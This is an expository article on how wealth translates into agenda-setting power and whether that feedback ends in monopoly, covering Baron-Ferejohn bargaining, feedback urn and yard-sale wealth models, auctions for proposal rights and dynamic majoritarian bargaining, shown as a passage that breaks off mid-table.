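# How wealth becomes power over the political agenda, and whether the feedback ends in monopoly

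## Wealth, proposal power and the feedback between them

People and firms with money can buy influence over what a government, council or committee decides, and those decisions can bring them more money. Social scientists have argued for more than a century about whether this loop ends with one person or a small group holding all the power, or whether something stops it first.

Much of the influence at stake is agenda power, the ability to put proposals to a decision or to keep them from one. In the United States Congress, committee chairs have this power because they act as gatekeepers for bills. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) cites Berry and Fowler's finding that chairs have disproportionate influence on policy, and Fouirnaies's finding that interest groups give more campaign money to legislators with procedural authority. Wealth and agenda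 power could therefore reinforce each other. For example, a hypothetical sugar company could donate to a chair who never lets a bill against the sugar tariff come to a vote, then put part of its protected profits into next year's donations. Fouirnaies's finding suggests only that interest groups expect something from powerful legislators, and doesn't prove that they get it.

The loop has two links: resources buy influence, as with the donation to the chair, and influence brings in resources, as with the tariff that survives. A model or study may cover only one link, and evidence for one is not evidence for the loop. If influence brings in resources but nobody can buy it, today's winner has no better chance than anyone else of winning tomorrow. If money buys influence but influence brings in no resources, the rich may get their way on many questions without growing richer by it. *The Economics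 of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) models both links, treating power as an asset that takes resources to build and raises its owner's chance of winning conflicts over resources. Many older models, including the one most of this literature starts from, have only the link from power to wealth.

### Why proposing is a power of its own

The right to propose lets a member choose what members vote on, and institutions can distribute this right quite differently from votes. Kalandrakis (2004), in *Proposal Rights and Political Power*, gives the example of the European Union's Council of Ministers, where large and small states held the presidency equally often although larger states had more votes.

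Kalandrakis also proved that, under practically any voting rule and however patient the players are, adjusting their chances to propose can produce any division of power. He measured a player's power as the share of a fixed prize that the player can expect to receive. If the chances to propose are fixed, changing the voting rule can't in general produce every division.

Kalandrakis's starkest example has three players, one of whom is a dictator in voting: a proposal passes if and only if she approves it. She gets to propose only about 3 percent of the time, and the other two split the rest. When one of them proposes, she accepts one twelfth of the prize because her own turn will probably not come soon. Before anyone is chosen to propose, she expects one ninth of the prize, and the two players whose votes have no effect expect four ninths each. The example assumes she cannot seize the right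 to propose, which a real dictator would presumably do first. But it shows that money can shift power without changing anyone's voting rights, and Kalandrakis counts American campaign finance among the practices that leave poorer people with less power.

### The Baron-Ferejohn model

The standard model of proposal power comes from *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989). A legislature with an odd number of members, n, has a prize of size 1 to divide. Each member cares only about their own share.

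1. A random draw picks one member as the proposer, each with probability 1/n.
2. The proposer names a division of the prize.
3. Everyone votes. If a majority says yes, the members receive their shares and the game ends.
4. If not, a new round starts with a new draw, in which the failed proposer takes part again. Waiting a round shrinks every payoff by the discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience.

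Let v be the amount a member expects to get before a draw. If an offer is voted down, a member expects v in the next round, which is worth dv today. So a member accepts any offer of at least dv and refuses anything less. The proposer already has one of the (n + 1)/2 votes needed and must buy the other (n − 1)/2. Paying more than dv for a vote, or buying more votes than the majority requires, would only reduce the proposer's share. The proposer therefore picks (n − 1)/2 members at random, gives each of them dv, gives everyone else nothing and keeps the rest.

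That leaves v. The first proposal passes, so the members divide the whole prize without delay, and since they are all alike before the draw, each expects an equal part of it: v = 1/n. A vote costs d/n, and the proposer keeps

1 − d(n − 1)/(2n).

With fully patient players (d = 1), the proposer's share is 2/3 when n = 3 and about 0.505 when n = 101. It falls as the legislature grows but stays above one half. The gap between the proposer and the members who supply the votes, however, grows much wider. In the group of three, the partner gets 1/3, half as much as the proposer. In the group of 101, each of the 50 partners gets 1/101, the proposer gets 51 times as much, and the other 50 members get nothing.

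Before the draw every member expects the same share, 1/n, but after it the shares are very unequal. A member who is not the proposer has an even chance of being offered d/n for their vote, and so expects d/(2n). Subtracting this from the proposer's share gives the value of the right to propose, which is 1 − d/2, or half of the prize for patient players, whatever the size of the group. A wealthy player would be competing for that sum if the right were for sale, but in Baron and Ferejohn's model it is not, since the draw ignores wealth.

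All of this assumes a closed rule, under which members vote on a proposal without amending it. Under an open rule, another member may amend it first. With three fully patient players, the first proposer's expected payoff is 2/3 under a closed rule and 2/5 under an open one, according to the formulas in Squintani's lecture *Models of Elections*. Amendments therefore seem to be a good check on agenda power, but perhaps a weaker one than Baron and Ferejohn thought. In *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, Britz and Gersbach (2026) reworked the open-rule game to allow for a member who would like to amend a proposal but would still vote for it to avoid delay. They found longer delays and less equal divisions than the original analysis did, and both problems get worse as the legislature grows.

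Real people fit the closed-rule prediction only roughly. Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003), in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, had groups of three students divide $30. Proposers took much less than predicted because partners refused small shares that, in theory, they should accept. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, varied the length of a three-player game. In single-round games among students at the California Institute of Technology, proposers who bought the vote of one weak partner kept 77 percent on average. In three-round games, which are harder to think through, first proposers across the experiment averaged less than half of the prize. Those more equal offers were close to the best that proposers could do, given how the others voted. The formula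 is therefore better read as what a proposer can extract from people who calculate well and expect others to do the same.

### The bargaining terms in a group of three

In Frechette and colleagues' game, players A, B and C have $30 to divide, and any two of them make a majority. A has drawn the right to propose. If all three are fully patient, A keeps $20, offers $10 to B or C, and leaves the other with nothing.

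The proposer keeps less when the other members are more patient. If d falls to 0.5, the $10 a partner can expect from waiting is worth only $5 now, so A buys the vote for $5 and keeps $25. If d were 0, A would keep everything.

Wealth most naturally enters through a player's recognition probability, which is the chance of making the next proposal. A higher chance is worth less than it seems, because it also makes the player's vote more expensive. In a version with only two rounds and no discounting, the proposer in the last round keeps all $30, since refusal leaves everyone with nothing. If A has a 40 percent chance of proposing in each round, and B and C have 30 percent each, then in the first round A's vote costs $12 and the others' votes cost $9. B and C therefore buy each other's votes and never A's. A expects to end up with $8.40, less than the $10.80 that B and C each expect, despite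 being the most likely to propose.

With no limit on the number of rounds, both the disadvantage and the advantage disappear. Frechette and colleagues state that every player then expects $10 whatever the recognition probabilities, but this is true only if no player's chance exceeds one half. Above one half, the others can no longer fully offset the favourite's higher chance by leaving the favourite out. A player with an 80 percent chance expects $20, and one who always proposes takes all $30. In this small game, then, wealth that raised a player's chance from a third to a half would not increase the player's expected payoff, but wealth that raised it further would increase it a lot.

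The proposer's share also depends on what players know about the next draw. Suppose a published calendar names B as the next proposer, and every later proposer will also be known one round ahead. Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2019), in *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining*, showed that A can then keep the whole $30, because C expects B to take everything next round and so gains nothing by voting A's proposal down. The result requires that players can rule out at least as many next proposers as there are votes in a majority, here two. They don't suggest that proposers in real legislatures have absolute power, but they warn that a transparent calendar may concentrate power.

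Voting weight is the share of the votes a player casts. In some of Frechette and colleagues' sessions, A and B had 45 votes each and C had 9. Any two players still made a majority, so C's 9 votes were worth as much as A's 45, and Baron and Ferejohn's theory again predicts $20 for whoever proposes. Under a rival rule, Gamson's law, partners split the prize in proportion to the votes they bring, so if A and C joined, A would get $25 and C $5. The experiment favoured Baron and Ferejohn on this point. In larger bodies weight can matter more. Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001) argue that power follows voting weight because a proposer can typically replace one heavy voter with several light ones.

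The status quo is the division that stays in force if a proposal fails. Baron and Ferejohn set it at zero for everyone. Suppose instead that there is a single round and that failure leaves B with $12 and C with $3. A offers C $3 and keeps $27, because C's vote costs less than B's. It therefore matters a great deal whether the division that passes today becomes tomorrow's status quo, as it does in some models of repeated bargaining.

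Finally, these predictions describe a Markov equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone and strategies depend only on the present state of the game, not on how it came about. For example, C accepts $10 from A whether or not A shut C out in the last round.

Without the Markov assumption, a group of five or more patient players can sustain any division, including one that gives everything to a single member. Everyone expects that division, the group votes down any other proposal, and the next proposer punishes whoever made it with a share of zero. Squintani gives the condition as d > (n + 2)/(2(n − 1)), so the discount factor d must exceed 0.875 for five players but only 0.515 for 101. One reason for setting such arrangements aside, which the class notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2016) mention, is that they require everyone to know the full history, and newly elected members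 may not. Real political groups do remember slights and favours, though, so the Markov assumption is a simplification that can leave out some very unequal outcomes as well as some very equal ones.

### Where the loop can end

Baron and Ferejohn's game stops after one division. If A, B and C instead divided a new $30 every year, with a fresh and equal draw each time, nothing would accumulate except by luck. Once today's share affects tomorrow's power, the long run could take one of four forms:

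- A lasting monopoly of power, or dictatorship: one player holds all the power and no later move undoes it. A gets $30 every year.
- A monopoly that passes from hand to hand: one player takes everything at any given time, but the player changes. A gets $30 this year and C gets it next year.
- Oligarchy: a few players, but more than one, hold all the power. A and B get $15 each and C is out for good.
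- Balance: power stays spread over all the players, and nobody can push the others out. Each gets about $10.

A temporary monopoly and a balance can have the same averages, since each player may receive about $10 a year over many years under both. Telling them apart requires following the same players over time. Even a long monopoly may be temporary, and a historical record that breaks off can't always show whether it was.

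The oldest prediction on this question is the "iron law of oligarchy", which the sociologist Robert Michels stated in 1911 in his book on political parties. Michels granted that people without power need to organise, and the passages reprinted as *Oligarchy* (1970) open with the claim that "Democracy is inconceivable without organization." But he argued that organisation also gives elected leaders power over their voters and delegates power over those who sent them, so that even a party founded to spread power ends up run by a few people.

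Michels's argument is about leaders and organisations, and only partly about money. Papazyan restates it more broadly as a prediction that in large enough groups a few people end up with both power and resources, and notes that the mechanism has stayed elusive for a century. His own model of many players competing for power yields a version of Michels's law. The best-known apparent exception is the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union that still had a working internal democracy in the 1950s.

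## Random models in which the rich gain an advantage

Wealth can concentrate even if nobody plans it. In the models below, players make no offers, cast no votes and never look ahead. A lottery determines who gains, and the players' holdings affect the odds or the stakes, so any monopoly comes from the feedback alone.

### An urn with feedback

Suppose two players hold 60 and 40 units of wealth, and at each step a lottery gives one new unit to one of them. Each player's chance of winning is proportional to their holdings raised to a power b, the feedback exponent, so the richer player wins the first lottery with probability 60^b / (60^b + 40^b). Mathematicians call this a generalised Pólya urn, with the players' holdings represented by balls of two colours. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, mention uses from competing car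 technologies to household wealth. As a model of agenda power, each lottery is a decision worth one unit, and b measures how steeply wealth raises the chance of getting one's way.

| Exponent b | Richer player's chance of the next unit | Richer player's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | one half |
| 1 | 0.60 | random, usually between 0.5 and 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1, almost certainly |

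The player's lead tends to grow if the chance is above their present share of 0.60, and to shrink if it is below. With b = 0.5 the chance is below the share, so the lead shrinks on average, and the players end up with equal shares wherever they started. With b = 1 the chance equals the share, so the shares stay the same on average and settle at random values. If both players had started with one unit, every final split would be equally likely. With b = 2 the chance is above the share, so the lead tends to grow. For any number of players, the shares become equal when b is below 1, settle at random values when b is 1, and go to a single winner when b is above 1.

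When b is above 1, the monopoly is also permanent, meaning that after some step one player wins every new unit. Oliveira gives a short proof in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*. In the proof, each player wins units on an independent clock, and a player with k units waits 1/k^b on average for the next one. The order in which units arrive then has the same probabilities as in the lottery. With b = 2, the waits of a player who starts with one unit average 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. These add up to only about 1.64, so the player would win infinitely many units in a finite time. One player reaches that point first, and all the steps of the lottery happen before then. The other player still has a finite number of units at that moment, so their wins must stop after some step. With b = 1, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to infinity, and both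 players go on winning forever.

Early luck usually determines the winner. With b = 2, a player who leads by 6 units to 4 becomes the monopolist roughly 85 percent of the time, and one who leads by 60 to 40 does so more than 99.9 percent of the time. But if b is only slightly above 1, the monopoly can take an extremely long time to appear. Oliveira showed that the chance that the eventual loser still has a sizeable share after n units shrinks like n^(1−b). With b = 2, doubling total wealth halves that chance. With b = 1.1, wealth has to grow about a thousandfold to halve it, which takes more than two centuries at 3 percent a year.

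According to *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024), if the winner's feedback is much stronger than the loser's and the monopoly comes late, the eventual loser typically wins most of the early units, so early records can be misleading about who will win.

A lasting lead needs less feedback than a lasting monopoly. The condition in *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) implies that one player eventually takes a permanent lead whenever b exceeds one half. When b is between one half and 1, that lead shrinks toward zero as a share of the total. Such a lead would hardly matter if power were proportional to wealth, but it would matter a lot if the richest player got all the power.

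### Fair trades that end in monopoly

In the urn model, nobody ever loses a unit, whereas asset-exchange models assume that total wealth is fixed and one player's gain is another's loss. In the best-known of these, the yard-sale model, two randomly chosen players meet at each step and bet a fixed fraction of the poorer player's wealth on a fair coin toss. The stake depends on the poorer player's wealth because a rich player who staked a fraction of their own wealth would risk far more than they could gain and would refuse to trade, according to *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025).

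Suppose the players have 60 and 40 units and the fraction is 10 percent. The poorer player first stakes 4 units. If they lose and then win, they go from 40 to 36 to 39.6. If they win and then lose, they go from 40 to 44 to 39.6. So a poorer player who wins as often as they lose still loses 1 percent of their wealth to the richer player every two trades.

With probability 1, a single player ends up owning everything, for any finite number of players. Börgers and Greengard (2023) call this the yard-sale theorem in *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*. The result is consistent with a fair coin, which leaves each player's expected wealth unchanged. Someone who starts with 40 of the 100 units has an expected final wealth of 40, and since that player must end with everything or nothing, the chance of getting everything is 40 percent.

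The theorem assumes that anyone can trade with anyone. *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025) describes Börgers and Greengard's result that, if players trade only with their neighbours on a network, several can stay rich as long as no two of them are neighbours. These players form an oligarchy whose members never compete directly.

### Advantage against redistribution

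Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, added two opposing forces to the yard-sale model:

- Redistribution: everyone pays a flat wealth tax at rate τ, and all players receive equal parts of the revenue. A player with wealth w gains τ(m − w), where m is average wealth, so those below the average gain and those above it lose.
- Wealth-attained advantage: the coin now favours the richer player, and the bias is proportional to the gap in wealth between the two. A coefficient ζ sets its size. Players with equal wealth still flip a fair coin.

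If ζ is below τ, wealth stays spread out, although unequally. If ζ is above τ, a vanishing fraction of the players, which Boghosian and colleagues call the oligarch, holds a share 1 − τ/ζ of all wealth. That is, any group of the richest players, however small, holds at least this share. With τ = 0.04, the share is 20 percent if ζ = 0.05 and 50 percent if ζ = 0.08. A vanishing fraction strictly makes sense only in an infinite population, but in simulations with 64 to 512 players, the richest player's share came closer to the formula as the number of players rose.

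A later paper makes it easier to see where the threshold comes from. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016), in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, showed that the oligarch's share c changes over time at the rate

c[ζ(1 − c) − τ].

An oligarch who holds a share c of total wealth loses τc to the tax and gains ζc(1 − c) from the advantage. The gain has this form because the bias grows with the oligarch's wealth, while the others' wealth, a share 1 − c of the total, limits the stakes. As c rises there is less left to win, and the oligarch's share stops growing when ζ(1 − c) falls to τ. If ζ is below τ, the share shrinks from any starting point.

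So above the threshold, one player or a tiny group becomes far richer than the others without removing them, which falls short of a complete monopoly. But this depends on how the advantage works. In an earlier version by Moukarzel and colleagues (2007), the richer player had the same extra chance of winning however small the gap, and past the threshold one player ended up with everything. The advantage might even go to the poorer player. In *Stochastic Maps, Wealth Distribution in Random Asset Exchange Models*, Sinha assumed that the poorer player bargains harder because the stake matters more to them. If this effect is strong enough, and the poorer player never stakes everything, wealth doesn't condense.

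### Fits to real wealth data

The best-known fit uses American data. Li, Boghosian and Li (2016), in *The Affine Wealth Model*, extended the model to let players go into debt, as about 11 percent of Americans had. They fitted it to ten rounds of the US Survey of Consumer Finances from 1989 to 2016, adding the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans, whom the survey leaves out. They compared the model with the data using Lorenz curves, which show the share of all wealth owned by the poorest 10 percent, the poorest 20 percent, and so on. The average distance between the model's curve and the data was below 0.16 percent. In all ten rounds the estimated ζ was above τ, and the oligarch's estimated share ranged from 22 percent in 2010 to 32 percent in 2007.

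The curves fit very well, but the oligarch's share is much less certain. For 2013 it is about 30 percent in the full model and only 8 percent in the version without debt. It is also hard to believe that a vanishing fraction of Americans owned 30 percent of the country's wealth, since the whole top 1 percent owned 35.5 percent that year, according to figures in Greenberg and Gao (2023), *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling*. This problem barely affects the measured error, because the model's Lorenz curve is vertical at the very top and Li and colleagues measure the horizontal distance to it, which can't exceed one percentage point for anyone in the top 1 percent. The fitted oligarch probably represents a large part of that top 1 percent. Li and colleagues also assume that the distribution is in equilibrium in every round, and they point out that more advantage has much the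 same effect as less redistribution, so the data don't determine either one well.

*Wages and Capital returns in a generalized Pólya urn* (Gottfried and Großkinsky, 2024) adds wages to the urn and fits it to German data. In this model, 30 percent of each new unit of wealth goes to all players in fixed proportions, as savings from wages, and the urn assigns the rest. Gottfried and Großkinsky simulated 10,000 players, each standing for about 7,000 adults, and looked for the exponent that would keep Germany's 2021 wealth distribution nearly stable. They found 1.07, which they rounded to 1.1. The simulated Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone owns the same) to 1 (one player owns everything), was between 0.72 and 0.76, compared with 0.75 in Germany.

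The simulation is less accurate in two respects. In three of the four runs, the richest 0.01 percent owned at most about 2 percent of the wealth, against 8 percent in Germany. Gottfried and Großkinsky attribute this to one player representing 7,000 very different people, 138 of them billionaires. The players with the highest wages also almost always became the richest, but the real rank correlation between income and wealth is only about 0.49. The model overstates this link partly because it has no inheritance. Gottfried and Großkinsky also tested a rival explanation, in which b = 1 and people with higher wages are simply better investors. When they set the skill gap to match the wealth share of the top 0.01 percent, the top 1 percent owned 40 percent of the wealth, against an actual 29 percent.

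In the German model the richest player would eventually own 45.8 percent of everything, though only after many centuries. With two players on equal wages, balance is the only stable outcome if wages make up at least (b − 1)/b of new wealth. That threshold is 9 percent for b = 1.1, and the simulated wage share was 30 percent, so such concentration couldn't happen with two players. Having more players helps the richest one in this model because an exponent above 1 gives small holdings a less than proportional chance of winning. A player who owns half of all wealth has a 50 percent chance of winning the next unit against a single rival who owns the other half, but a 72 percent chance against 9,999 rivals who split that half equally.

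### Coalitions, votes and foresight

That last result depends on the 9,999 rivals never joining forces. If they pooled their wealth and played as one, the richest player's chance would fall back to 50 percent. Random models can include coalitions, but only ones that form by a fixed rule. Greenberg and Gao describe a model by Lim and Min (2020) in which a poorer player who meets a rich one automatically gathers partners, and wins with a probability equal to the coalition's share of the two sides' combined wealth. Without this rule, the middle of the wealth distribution collapses. Players in the model don't decide whether to join, and they can't be bribed to leave.

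The players in the urn model also can't foresee anything. A higher chance of winning is always an advantage there, since the others can't react to it. In the two-round bargaining game, A's higher chance of proposing backfired because B and C took it into account.

They also can't vote, which matters most for the tax. Boghosian and colleagues keep τ fixed however rich the oligarch becomes, although agenda power can decide things like tax rates. Suppose instead that the oligarch's influence cuts the tax from τ to τ(1 − c). The oligarch's share then changes at the rate c(1 − c)(ζ − τ), which stays positive until c reaches 1. With τ = 0.04 and ζ = 0.05, the share grows to a complete monopoly instead of stopping at 20 percent. If voters respond to the oligarch's rise by increasing the tax to τ(1 + c), growth stops at 11 percent. The long-run outcome thus depends on a political reaction that the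 model leaves out.

The advantage isn't derived from politics either. Li and colleagues justify it by the higher investment returns and cheaper loans that rich people get. Gottfried and Großkinsky list political influence among several possible causes of higher returns, along with skill, better information, tax evasion and a greater tolerance for risk, and b combines the effects of all of them. Greenberg and Gao object that models which impose a parameter of this kind leave the source of inequality unexplained. The fits are therefore decent evidence that wealth brings in more wealth, but not of how much of this effect comes from power over decisions. To show that, a model has to derive the advantage from the players' own choices, as in models where players can buy the right to propose.

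## Selling the right to propose

In Baron and Ferejohn's model, nobody can buy the right to propose. Ali (2015), in *Recognition for sale*, put it up for auction. The buyer's advantage then comes from the players' own choices and not from a fixed coefficient, as it did in the random models. Ali has in mind a group whose chair or chief executive picks the proposers and may respond to bribes or lobbying. Each round has three steps:

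1. All players bid at the same time.
2. The highest bidder becomes the proposer, and every player pays their own bid, including the losers.
3. The proposer names a division of the prize, and the others vote. If the proposal fails, a new round starts with a new auction, and waiting shrinks every payoff by the discount factor d.

Economists call this an all-pay auction. It suits bribery because buyers of something illegal can't easily commit to paying after they win, so they pay in advance.

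Ali proved that when players bid in an auction for the right to propose, the first proposer keeps the whole prize under any voting rule that gives no single player a veto. Without the auction, a proposer in a group of three patient players keeps only two thirds.

### Three bidders

In slides on the same model (2015), Ali works through a case with three equal players, majority rule and two rounds. Suppose the players are A, B and C with their $30. As in the earlier two-round game, the last proposer keeps everything, so the players compete for $30 in the last auction.

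No player can safely settle on a fixed bid. If the others knew that A would bid $20, B could bid $21, and A would lose $20. The players therefore randomise. In one equilibrium, half of each player's bids are below $7.50, so a bid of $7.50 beats both rivals a quarter of the time. On average it brings in a quarter of $30, or $7.50, which is exactly what it costs. The same is true of every other bid up to $30, so each player's expected gain is zero. It is also zero in the other equilibria, such as one where A stays out and B and C bid anything from $0 to $30 with equal probability.

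In the first round, anyone who votes a proposal down gets only a place in the second auction, which is worth nothing. Votes are therefore free, and the first proposer keeps the $30. The same reasoning works backwards through any fixed number of rounds.

If there is no last round, Ali makes the Markov assumption and uses Siegel's (2009) result that, in an all-pay auction, all players except at most one expect no more than they would get by losing. Let W be what one of these players expects before an auction. A loser gets at most dW, the price of their vote, so W can't be more than dW. Since d is below 1, W must be zero. At most one player's vote therefore has a positive price, and if no player has a veto, the proposer never needs that vote.

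### Who gains

When bidders are equal, the three bids add up to $30 on average, so the whole prize goes to whoever sells the right to propose. The winner may make a large profit in a particular auction, but before the bidding nobody expects a profit. Making only the winner pay doesn't change this, since the first proposer still takes everything and equal bidders still bid until they expect no profit.

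Bidders can also be unequal. Suppose the bidder with the highest score wins the auction and takes the whole $30, and a point costs A 33 cents, B 50 cents and C a dollar. Wealth could be one reason for such a difference, since giving up a dollar hurts a rich player less. B would spend at most $30, which buys 60 points. A can match that for $20, so A expects to gain $10, while B and C expect to break even. A wins about two thirds of the time and B wins the rest. The players here never run out of cash, which is a serious omission in a model of wealth. Ali points to work by Board and Zwiebel in which two bargainers have limited budgets.

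The auction also gives equal players no reason to make the prize bigger. If one of them could spend $1 before bargaining to raise the prize from $30 to $60, the players would bid $60 in total instead of $30, and the investor would never get the dollar back. Ali shows that equal players invest nothing, whatever the voting rule. A stronger bidder would still have some reason to invest, since A keeps a third of any prize in the example above. Merlo and Wilson found that with random proposers and a unanimity rule, groups delay agreement when delay is efficient. If the right to propose is for sale, equal players settle at once even when the prize may grow, because waiting only leads to another auction.

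Selling the right to propose only some of the time still does some of the damage. Suppose the highest bidder proposes half of the time, and otherwise each player has an equal chance of proposing. With three fully patient players, Ali's formulas imply that the proposer keeps $23.33, compared with $20 when nothing is for sale, and that total bids are $10. Total bids would also be $10 in a group of 101, because for a given majority requirement the value of winning doesn't depend on the number of players.

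### What a veto changes

Unanimity gives everyone a veto, but it doesn't stop the proposer from taking everything when the bidders are equal. They all expect zero from the next auction, so they accept zero now.

When bidders are unequal, a unanimity rule protects only the strongest. Ali's example uses the bidding costs above and d = 0.5. A, the strongest bidder, expects $15 before the auction, so waiting for the next auction is worth $7.50 to A. If B or C wins, the winner must offer A $7.50 and can keep $22.50. If A wins, A keeps everything, because B and C still expect nothing from waiting. The veto therefore raises A's expected gain from $10 to $15 and leaves the others at zero.

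Patience makes this worse. In the example, A expects a share 1/(3 − 2d) of the prize, which is $25 when d = 0.9 and approaches the full $30 as d approaches 1. B has little reason to bid against A, since B would have to give A most of the prize even after winning. So A gets nearly the whole prize and pays almost nothing, even when somebody else proposes.

### When money buys only a better chance

Outspending a rival by a dollar doesn't usually guarantee a lobbyist control of the agenda. *Proposal power and majority rule in multilateral bargaining with costly recognition* (Yildirim, 2007) models the competition as a contest in which effort raises the chance of proposing. In the simplest version, a player who makes 60 percent of the total effort has a 60 percent chance. Because a slightly higher bid no longer guarantees the right to propose, players spend less and expect to keep something. They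 therefore demand a share in return for their votes.

The table shows what Yildirim's formulas imply for three identical players with d = 0.9 who divide $30.

| Votes needed | Proposer keeps | Total spending | Each player expects, after spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the proposer decides alone) | $30.00 | $20.00 | $3.33 |
| 2 (majority) | $25.71 | $15.71 | $4.76 |
| 3 (unanimity) | $15.00 | $5.00 | $8.33 |

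Yildirim proved that unanimity wastes the least effort when players are identical and make a new effort in every round. The proposer must pay for every vote, which makes proposing less valuable. Quérou and Soubeyran (2010), in *On the (In-)Efficiency of Unanimity in Multilateral Bargaining with Endogenous Recognition*, found that less inclusive rules may waste less when players differ slightly in patience and make a single effort that counts for the whole negotiation.

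A small cost advantage may bring no gain under majority rule. In one of Yildirim's examples, a unit of effort costs the three players 1, 1.02 and 1.05. The lowest-cost player proposes 36 percent of the time and the highest-cost player 30 percent, yet all three expect 16 percent of the prize. The lowest-cost player spends more, and the others leave that player out of their majorities more often. With costs of 0.7, 1 and 1.3, the lowest-cost player proposes 56 percent of the time, and the expected shares are 31, 14 and 4 percent. Similarly, in the earlier bargaining game, a higher chance of proposing raised a player's expected share only once that chance exceeded one half.

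Yildirim also considers the case where part of each player's chance of proposing is fixed in advance and players compete for the rest. Under majority rule, a player with a higher fixed chance spends at least as much on this competition as an otherwise identical rival. Others must offer that player more for their vote, so they tend to leave the player out, and the player has more to gain from proposing. In this model, existing power gives a player reason to buy more, though only within a single negotiation.

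### Who would want such a contest

In Yildirim's model the effort is pure waste, but the person who runs the contest may benefit from it. Executives work harder when they compete to become the next chief executive, and activists campaign for the party they want to lead. *Orchestrating Organizational Politics* (Fu, Wu and Zhu, 2024) studies what rules a designer would choose when the effort is useful to them. The designer sets the number of votes a proposal needs and can tilt the contest by giving some players' efforts more weight or by giving them a head start.

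The best design always lets the proposer decide alone, because this makes the prize for winning as large as possible and the designer can then use the weights to even out the players' chances. This holds even if the designer cares about equal chances of proposing. That is a weak kind of fairness, since the winner still takes everything.

The result depends on the designer controlling both the contest rules and the voting rule. In a four-player example, Fu and colleagues fix the contest rules and let the designer choose only the voting rule. Total effort is then 3.0011 when a proposal needs two votes and 3.0000 when it needs one. The difference is tiny, but it shows that a dictatorial rule isn't always best for a designer who can't change the contest rules. I expect the incentive to matter outside the model too, because someone who profits from the competition has a reason to keep the prize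 large, and so to oppose the vetoes and majority requirements that would shrink it.

### The same result without a sale

A published calendar of proposers also lets the first proposer keep everything. Ali and colleagues prove this by tracking the price of a vote from round to round. Suppose A proposes now, everyone knows that B is next, d = 0.9, and C refuses anything below $3. Since C won't propose next, C must be hoping for at least $3.33 from B. B would pay that much only if no vote were cheaper, so somebody who won't propose in the round after B's must be holding out for $3.33, and hoping for $3.70 later. After 22 rounds, somebody would have to hope for more than the entire $30. C therefore can't hold out for $3, and the same argument rules out any other amount, so A pays nothing.

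Votes are cheap here for a different reason. In the auction, anybody might propose next, but players expect to spend their potential gains on bidding. With a calendar, most players know that they won't propose next. Requiring unanimity leads to roughly equal shares among patient players who take turns proposing, but it changes nothing for equal bidders in an auction.

The first proposer's power grows as members become better able to predict who will propose next. In a very large legislature with majority rule and patient members, the first proposer keeps half of the prize if members can't rule anyone out as the next proposer. The share rises to 60 percent if they can rule out a quarter of the legislature, 75 percent if they can rule out 40 percent, and 100 percent if they can rule out half.

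This makes the problem harder to fix by banning the sale. Ali warns in his slides that too many constraints on who gets agenda power make the next proposer predictable. A fixed rota would stop the bribes but still let the first proposer take everything. A chair with well-known favourites has a similar effect. Keeping the choice secret until the last moment avoids predictability, but Ali and colleagues acknowledge the common view that opaque institutions are more open to corruption.

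Laboratory results are much less extreme. When Agranov and colleagues varied how much students knew about future proposers in three-round games, the first proposer's share didn't change. Many students didn't work out which player would accept the smallest share. When students at the University of California, Irvine knew the whole order of proposers, only 54 percent of the offers that paid a single partner went to the player in the weak position. Ali's auction result requires similar foresight, so it probably also overstates what a real buyer of agenda power could take.

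### One negotiation at a time

In all of these models the game ends when a division passes, so the share of the prize that a player gains by buying the right to propose doesn't affect anyone's chances in the next negotiation. According to Ali's slides, the result extends to bidding costs that depend on what happened earlier, if the number of rounds is finite, but these are still rounds of the same negotiation.

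If A, B and C held Ali's auction for a new $30 every year, equal bidders would each win about one year in three, so the monopoly would pass among them. They wouldn't grow richer on average, because their bids would use up their winnings. With the unequal costs above, A would win two years in three and gain $10 a year on average. But A's advantage would be the same in year 50 as in year 1, because it comes from the assumed costs, not from earlier wins. For A's lead to grow into a lasting monopoly, the $10 would have to lower A's bidding costs the next year or buy A a better position in some other way.

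## Repeated bargaining in which today's share sets tomorrow's power

The status quo is the simplest thing that can carry over from one negotiation to the next. In *A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game* (Kalandrakis 2004), three players divide a new prize every period, without end. Each player has a one-in-three chance of making the period's only proposal, which needs two of the three votes to pass. If it fails, the last division applies again. Wealth only makes it easier for a player to refuse a proposal, since a player who got $12 last period may get $12 again if the new proposal fails. It doesn't bring extra votes or a better chance of proposing.

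Kalandrakis found an equilibrium in which, despite what looks like decent protection for everyone, the proposer ends up taking the whole prize every time, whatever the starting division and however patient the players. Earlier numerical work on similar games had suggested that policy would settle near the middle.

Suppose A, B and C divide $30 a year, and A took all of it last year. Now B proposes to take everything. If C votes no, A gets the $30 again and C still gets nothing. C's chance of proposing next year is one in three either way, so C has no reason to refuse, and B wins with two votes. The same argument works for any proposer, so each year a randomly chosen player takes the whole $30, and the monopoly moves between players. The players in the model care only about expected money, so they value $30 one year in three the same as $10 every year.

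### A round from two starting divisions

It takes a few rounds to get there. *On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games* (Kalandrakis 2001) gives formulas for the smallest share each player will accept in return for a vote, from any starting division. The table shows what they imply for d = 0.9 when A, B and C start with 40, 35 and 25 percent of the prize, and when they start with 60, 30 and 10 percent.

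| Last year's division (A, B, C) | Proposer | Partner and price | Proposer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12, $10.50, $7.50 | A | C, $7 | $23 |
| $12, $10.50, $7.50 | B | usually C, sometimes A, $7 | $23 |
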